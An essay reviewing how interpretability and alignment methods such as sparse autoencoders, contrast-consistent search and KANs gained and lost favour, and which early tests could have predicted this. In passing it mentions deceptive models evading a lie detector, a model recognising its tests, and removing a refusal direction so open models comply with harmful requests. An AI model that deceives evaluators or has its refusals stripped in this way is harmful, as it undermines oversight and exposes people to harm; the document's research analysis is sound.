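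In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field selects for work on easy problems. He imagines two newcomers with a few months of funding each. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, realises that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He produces modest but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though it is very difficult to measure whether his work will help humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most of the researchers who remain will be working on easy problems.

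Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, but he doesn't think they are. He also thinks many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of finding no starting point, then invent a reason to prefer an easier one. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a separate community.

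A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Others pointed out that theorists who go years without testing their ideas can easily go wrong, and that the known objections to debate don't prove it will fail. Funders can also hardly tell good work from bad if good work produces no results for years.

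Leo Gao of OpenAI answered that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. He added that popularity had been a bad guide in AI research generally, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how language models improve with scale. Wentworth agreed that most work everywhere is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular, except in interpretability, where he thought the selection pressures were not too bad. He thought interpretability could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected.

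His argument fits contrast-consistent search well, since researchers could show progress only on questions they could already answer. It fits the end of the SAE wave at DeepMind less well, because the team could have kept improving reconstruction scores and publishing the results, but it ran harder tests and then changed course. Selection for easy results is evidently strong, but a team with secure funding can resist it.

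### Costs and benefits of crowding

The main loss from a wave is the work that people would otherwise have done, and its size depends on who joins. The field loses very little when a physicist starts with KANs and later moves to another alignment method, but an experienced researcher who spends a year on a method that fails could have spent it on something better. Some areas do look neglected. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, only 9 were about control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and 5 were about model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave). These counts understate the work in both areas, though, because much of it appears in reports and blog posts.

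Crowding also leads researchers to make the same mistakes. Many SAE developers measured progress by the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so a weakness in that measure affected most of their results. If they had started from different tasks, someone would have been more likely to notice early that better reconstruction didn't make SAEs more useful.

But people also learn skills during a wave, and those skills often transfer. Several people who had helped develop SAEs later tested them against simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison on 113 data sets, went on to work on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. Oncogene researchers likewise learned techniques they could use in almost any branch of biology. The student who had switched from immunology told Fujimura that he could always change again if the work turned out not to matter.

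Shared tools are useful even to a method's critics. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' study and DeepMind's tests on harmful intent all used SAEs from Gemma Scope. If each team had needed to train its own, the negative results would have taken longer and been easier to blame on bad training.

Larger crowds may also settle questions sooner. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of running the decisive test in a given year. One team would take ten years on average, but with 20 independent teams, the chance that at least one runs it within a year is 88%. The actual waves are roughly consistent with this. Basu and colleagues published their tests of influence functions on deep networks after three years. DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs about a year and a half after the first good results on language models. Yu and colleagues published their comparison of KANs with ordinary networks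 after only three months. But these are just three cases, the field as a whole was growing, and small KANs are much easier to test than SAEs on a large language model.

The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently and that some of them try the decisive test. Many teams busy with new variants may take longer to run that test than one sceptical team. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues could have added an ordinary linear probe to their 61 classification tasks with little extra work, which might have revealed the problem months earlier.

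## Which early signs could have predicted the outcome

Developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could have compared them with ordinary linear probes from the beginning. Experienced researchers have published rules for judging new methods that are meant to catch this sort of omission, and six are specific enough to apply within months of a method's first paper. The method should beat a strong simple baseline, already do something new, outperform a random control, do well on a metric independent of the method, produce the same results when outsiders test it, and be useful enough to justify the resources it requires.

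### Who proposed the rules

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how weak baselines have misled whole lines of research. A series of complicated new network designs seemed to outperform the LSTM, a 1997 design for processing sequences such as text. Gábor Melis and colleagues then tuned the settings of old and new designs equally carefully, and the plain LSTM performed best. In research on search engines, people kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines, so a long run of reported improvements produced almost no overall progress.

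Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels hoped SAEs would do better when they tested SAE probes. Several early results looked promising, but each time the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a good baseline.

The second rule, doing something new today, goes back at least to Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), he argued that a problem is important only if someone has a "reasonable attack" on it. Antigravity would be worth a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on it because nobody knew where to start.

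Hamming also used a digital computer on a problem that the best analogue computers couldn't solve. His first method was crude but gave the answer. He expected every analogue laboratory to search his report for flaws, so he worked out a better method. It gave the same numbers, but it showed beyond question that a digital computer could outperform analogue computers on the kind of problem they were used for.

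In *Two rules for good research taste*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga) gives a harsher rule. He avoids any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has shown promise but no impressive results. He spent years on Bayesian machine learning, which tracks a model's uncertainty with probability theory, before concluding that it would never work for neural networks. His list of directions to avoid includes Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), but he probably wrote it after the first disappointing tests, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

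Adebayo and colleagues' work on saliency maps and Hewitt and Liang's on probes introduced random controls to interpretability. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda recommends more generally that researchers test the simple, boring explanation. He often dismisses a paper because he sees such an explanation that the researchers didn't check. He estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough.

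*StefanHex's Shortform* gives an example from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can rebuild an activation of 512 numbers from about 100 latents, which at first looked like solid evidence that activations are made of sparse features. The boring explanation is that activations fall into clusters, as many kinds of data do. If so, an ordinary clustering method might rebuild them about as well, and the SAE's success would be weak evidence for sparse features.

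The fourth rule concerns the choice of metric. Researchers usually judged SAEs by reconstruction error and the number of active latents, which are close to the two quantities that SAE training minimises. A good score therefore shows mainly that the training worked. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that anyone who wants perfect reconstruction can use the network's own neurons, which are less sparse than latents. Nobody would say that listing those neurons explains the network.

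Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests asking whether success on a task would change your mind about progress towards the goal. Even a task that passes this test can become a poor measure of progress if researchers over-optimise for it. The team imagines a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any model that deceives less openly.

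Replication by people who expect a result and judge it by eye is clearly weaker evidence than replication by a sceptic. Lipton and Steinhardt mention N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Many of his colleagues in France also reported seeing its effects, faint changes in brightness. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers kept reporting the effect.

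The last rule is that a method should be useful enough to justify the work it takes. Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. A method that only matches existing ones can also fall short if it is harder to use. In *Trying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Practice*, cprimozic found that KANs could usually come close to or match ordinary networks of the same size, but took a lot of tuning and were much more complicated to program. To catch such problems early, Nanda asks how he could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed, then runs quick, rough experiments on the smallest suitable model.

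### The rules applied to six methods

The table applies the rules to what people knew within about six months of each method's launch. For SAEs, the launch is autumn 2023, when the first good results on language models appeared. A fair test could have shown the method's main claim to be wrong, either by comparing the method with a strong alternative or by checking its results against a known right answer. "None known" means apparently nobody ran a fair test in that early period.

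| | Influence functions (2017) | Contrast-consistent search (2022) | KANs (2024) | SAEs (2023) | Linear probes (2016) | Steering vectors (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a strong simple baseline | Yes, in a convex model | Hardly | Only at equal size | Weak baselines only | None known | Partly |
| Did something new | Yes, in small models | No | Yes, for short formulas | Yes, but for no particular task | Yes | Yes |
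| Passed a random control | None known | None known | None known | Yes, in the developers' judgement | None known | Yes, in small tests |
| Used an independent metric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Gave outsiders the same results | None known | Yes, but with a simpler explanation | Only on formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repaid its cost | Only in small models | Unclear | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
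| Time to first fair test | 3 years | 1 year | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year |
| Position in late 2026 | Revived with weaker claims | Faded | Used in some science | Used mainly for discovery | Lasting | Common in research |

Comparisons with baselines gave the clearest early warnings. In the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a simple alternative that didn't use consistency did almost as well, and a supervised probe did much better. The consistency argument therefore contributed very little, which a reader could have seen on the day the paper came out. Liu and colleagues compared Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters but needed much less computation, and a reader on LessWrong questioned this almost immediately. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents had beaten only baselines that nobody would choose for detecting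 harmful requests.

Believing only what each launch paper had tested against a reasonable alternative would have worked quite well, though the rule is more useful for judging single claims than whole methods. For example, Koh and Liang's claim about using influence functions to find mislabelled emails, which they had tested against a baseline, has survived, but their claim about deep networks, which they had hardly tested, failed. Similarly, KANs' advantage at fitting special functions held up at equal size, while the broader claims about them did not.

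An independent metric was a much weaker predictor than one might expect. Developers tested influence functions against retraining, CCS against labelled questions and KANs against known formulas, but performance on the chosen tasks didn't show whether the methods would work where it mattered. CCS was supposed to work where nobody knows the answers, and KANs were supposed to replace ordinary networks generally.

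Replication didn't predict the outcome for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two teams found readable latents at about the same time in 2023, and many others have found them since, so that result was real. The inference that such latents would make SAEs better than simpler tools failed, but repeating the original experiments couldn't test it.

The random controls also call for scepticism. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues judged that their SAE had passed such a control, but Heap and colleagues later found that label scores often fail to separate trained networks from random ones. Both can be right, because Bricken and colleagues looked at the latents themselves and Heap and colleagues mainly tested the scores. But an early pass based on the developers' own judgement was weak evidence. Turner's group ran a simpler control on steering vectors by adding random vectors of the same length to GPT-2's activations,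 and the text changed little.

Methods that take very little compute, such as linear probes and steering vectors, seem to stay in use longer. This may have more to do with popularity than with whether their results are correct. People keep using such a method even if it works only moderately well, because they lose little when it fails, whereas they need a good reason each time they run one that takes a lot of compute.

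### Why fair tests came late

Yu and colleagues tested KANs after three months. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS after a year, and after about the same time Daniel Tan and colleagues measured how often steering vectors push in the wrong direction. Farrell and colleagues compared SAE-based unlearning with an established method about a year after the first good SAE results, and the tests on detection came some months later. Hewitt and Liang tested probes in 2019, and Basu and colleagues tested influence functions in 2020, in each case after about three years.

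Researchers could have run most of these tests when the methods were introduced. The tests required only an irrelevant word added to some prompts, random labels, or networks small enough to retrain many times. SAEs are a partial exception, because early ones were trained on such weak language models that failure on a difficult safety task might have been uninformative.

Nobody has measured how much harm the delays did. A year's delay does little harm if only a handful of people use the method in the meantime, as with CCS. The delay for SAEs mattered more because many people started using them during it, in 2024.

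Early warnings also don't help unless someone acts on them. Before the main negative results, Bushnaq complained that SAEs badly damage the models they are inserted into, and the replies mostly agreed with him. He also suggested that whenever researchers replace part of a model with an approximation, they should spend some time talking to the degraded model to find out how it has become worse. This takes almost no work, and a single loss figure can't show whether the model has lost rare facts, its grasp of long texts or something relevant to safety.

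### False alarms

Good work can also fail a strict rule. Lipton and Steinhardt want researchers to run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. They admit that the best-known paper in modern image recognition would have failed this test. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton combined several techniques in one network without running ablations, and others later found that some were unnecessary. Waiting for ablations might not have been worth it, because experiments took so much computation then and the results were so important. The paper would have passed the baseline rule, because its network's error rate on ImageNet was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

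A bad theory can also be a false alarm. Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks, came with a theorem about convex problems, but people mostly use it on networks whose losses aren't convex. The proof later turned out to be wrong. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations during training, came with an explanation that Lipton and Steinhardt consider too vague to be true or false, and later work suggested it was wrong. Both techniques spread because they improved training. A poor theory is therefore weak evidence against a method that already has strong results. It matters more when the theory is the main argument for the method, as it was for CCS on questions without known answers.

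Garriga-Alonso's second rule is to distrust results that hold only in an infinite limit, such as theories of infinitely wide networks. He mentions an exception, one such theory that led to a practical recipe for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one.

Early warning signs might also have been misleading for two of the six methods in the table. In 2019, someone who took the random control seriously would have discounted much of the research on how language models represent grammar. That would have been reasonable, but anyone who gave up on probes altogether would have missed their later use as monitors. Influence functions looked even worse after 2020, and researchers who dropped them then would have been right to doubt the original claim but would have underestimated the method's future.

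A method can do worse than a baseline on the standard task and still be valuable where the baseline isn't available, as steering vectors show. On AxBench, asking the model for a concept worked far better than adding a vector, so the baseline rule would have rejected steering for that purpose. Yet Anthropic needed a steering vector when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started recognising its tests. Google DeepMind explains that better training data or fine-tuning often solves such problems, but that sufficiently realistic test data are very hard to make.

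KANs may yet provide another example. They run slowly on graphics cards, which are built for multiplying matrices. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, and it can store each of a KAN's one-variable curves as a small table of values. Gupta's *Ultrafast FPGA-based inference and online learning using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes designs for FPGAs and won the best paper award at a 2026 conference on these chips. Judging methods by the computation they need gave the right answer for language models on current hardware, but the answer changes with the hardware.

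Guesses about cost are especially unreliable. Before reinforcement learning from human feedback became popular, many researchers wrongly expected human judgements to be too expensive for training AI.

Hamming admits that he misjudged a Bell Labs colleague named Clogston, whom he would have fired. John Pierce, who ran the group, kept Clogston on, and Clogston later invented a new kind of cable and had a steady stream of good ideas. Hamming advises researchers to tolerate ambiguity, believing a theory enough to go ahead with it but doubting it enough to notice its faults. He cites Darwin, who wrote down every piece of evidence against his own beliefs because he would otherwise forget it.

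### The objection to baselines

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing interpretability research against baselines selects the wrong research. Interpretability researchers have to put extra effort into studying a model's internals, then compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and don't need that effort. Research survives if it beats those methods, which may not be the research that taught anyone how the model functions.

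Interpretability has purposes other than detection and steering, which is a good reason not to use scores on those tasks as its only measure. But a claim to understand a model can still be tested rigorously if it predicts something surprising. Google DeepMind gives the example of the claim that a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers tried this on a range of open models, and the models complied.

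The team also lets researchers follow their curiosity without a target for a limited time, ideally two weeks. After that, they have to find a task that could show whether their insight is right, or move on if they can't think of one. Two weeks would have been far too short to develop the theory behind a method like SAEs, but long enough to choose a few tasks on which SAEs should outperform other methods.

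Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks the tests have led to an overcorrection, with people now telling him that SAEs don't work. In his view, Heap and colleagues' results are better evidence of poor automatic labels than of problems with SAEs. He also describes a way to use an SAE despite its errors, in which researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and everything it missed, then measure how much a behaviour depends on each. They can trust the latents to explain the behaviour if the missed part hardly matters for it, but not if that part matters a lot.

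That is a sensible safeguard, and it answers part of Bushnaq's criticism, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat simpler methods at anything. Garriga-Alonso says SAEs didn't help his own research, which was on networks small enough to analyse by hand. His argument for SAEs depends mostly on how much they might improve, so by his own rule about promise and results he should be wary of it.

### How far six cases can be trusted

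The table covers only six methods, chosen because their stories were already well known. A random sample of alignment methods would include many forgotten ones, some of which may have followed every rule. Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each method turned out, so they could easily rate the same evidence "partly" for a success and "hardly" for a failure.

The baseline rule's good record could be luck. A rule that predicted outcomes by coin toss would be right about at least five of the six methods 11% of the time. With six such rules, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 50%. There are, however, independent reasons to expect the baseline rule to work.

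Some of the rules also came from the cases they are supposed to predict. Google DeepMind's team wrote its advice after its disappointment with SAEs, and Kantamneni and Engels drew theirs from the same tests. Hamming's talk and Lipton and Steinhardt's paper are better evidence because both predate CCS, KANs and the SAE wave. Lipton and Steinhardt asked for stronger baselines more than four years before any of these appeared.

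The outcomes may also change. Influence functions would have looked like a failure in 2021 but later recovered, and KANs or SAEs could too. A much better test would be to apply the rules now to natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and the claim that neurons are already readable, publish the predictions, and check them in a few years.

### Predicting which topics will grow

Other researchers have tested predictions on far more cases. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, June 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used software to extract keywords and counted how often each topic appeared per year. Some topics grew steadily, such as reinforcement learning. Others stayed small for years and then surged, such as large language models and the diffusion models behind many image generators.

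They then defined an early-warning signature for a surge. A topic has the signature if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. A topic counted as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

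| | Surged | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Had the signature | 19 | 52 |
| Did not have it | 11 | 141 |

Of the signature's 71 warnings, 19 were right, a precision of 27%. It caught 19 of the 30 surges, a recall of 63%. Those 30 surges came from 223 topics, a base rate of 13.5%. Picking 71 topics at random would have caught about 10 surges on average, so the signature caught roughly twice as many as chance would.

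The test is probably a little too favourable to the signature. Khanbayov and Kurban set the exact thresholds using older data, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five topics that had surged. These included large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way to build three-dimensional scenes from photographs), which took off after 2021, in the period the signature was supposed to predict.

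The definition of a surge is also less strict than it sounds, because the whole field was growing. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown about 2.3-fold. To triple by 2025, it had to raise its share by only about a third. The threshold therefore depends on the field's growth, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids this. Some of the false alarms, such as federated learning (training a model on data that stay on many separate devices), reached 2.5 times their 2022 level and just missed the threshold.

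Interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, was one of the 11 surges the signature missed. It failed the first condition because it was already a topic before 2020. A revival of an old method, such as influence functions, would probably fail the same condition.

For 2025, the signature flags 126 topics. If its precision stays the same, about 34 of them will surge. One of the flagged topics is mechanistic interpretability, which rose from 27 papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban expect it to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

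That may well happen, but none of these figures measure whether a topic's claims are true. The signature uses only the number of papers, their dates and where they appeared. Mechanistic interpretability grew almost fourfold in the same year that several groups showed that its most popular method performed worse than simple baselines. Khanbayov and Kurban nevertheless offer the signature as a practical guide for researchers choosing a direction. It might help someone who wants to join a growing topic early, but a single comparison with a linear probe would be better evidence of whether the topic's main method works.

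### Predicting results and replications

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two competing ideas had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The ideas came from conference papers, and a pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

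The system got 64% right on ideas about language processing, while human experts got 49%, no better than guessing. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 also did no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, the system was right about 64% of the time, and there it could not have benefited from how researchers write up successes. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are probably well below what is possible now.

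The experts' result is a reason for modesty about research judgement. Nanda compares developing such judgement to training a network on very little data, because researchers may wait months to learn whether an idea was good. But the experts' task was narrower than the decisions in this field, because Wen and colleagues supplied the benchmarks and asked which idea would do best on them. A perfect predictor of benchmark results would have shown SAE developers which variant would reconstruct activations best, but reconstruction was the wrong metric to improve.

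Social scientists have tested how well people can forecast whether findings will replicate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a repeated experiment gives the original result, so the price reflects how likely the traders think that is. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects covering 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences, roughly half of which replicated. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings. Simple surveys of similar experts were almost as informative, so most of the benefit came from asking many people rather than from trading.

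Nobody seems to have run a prediction market on the main methods in alignment research. The wording of the contracts would matter a great deal. In 2023, traders should have bet that other teams would also find readable latents in language models, and they would have been right. But to learn anything about the value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they would have had to bet on whether a probe built on SAE latents would beat an ordinary linear probe on data chosen by a third party. Writing that contract would probably have prompted someone to run the test.
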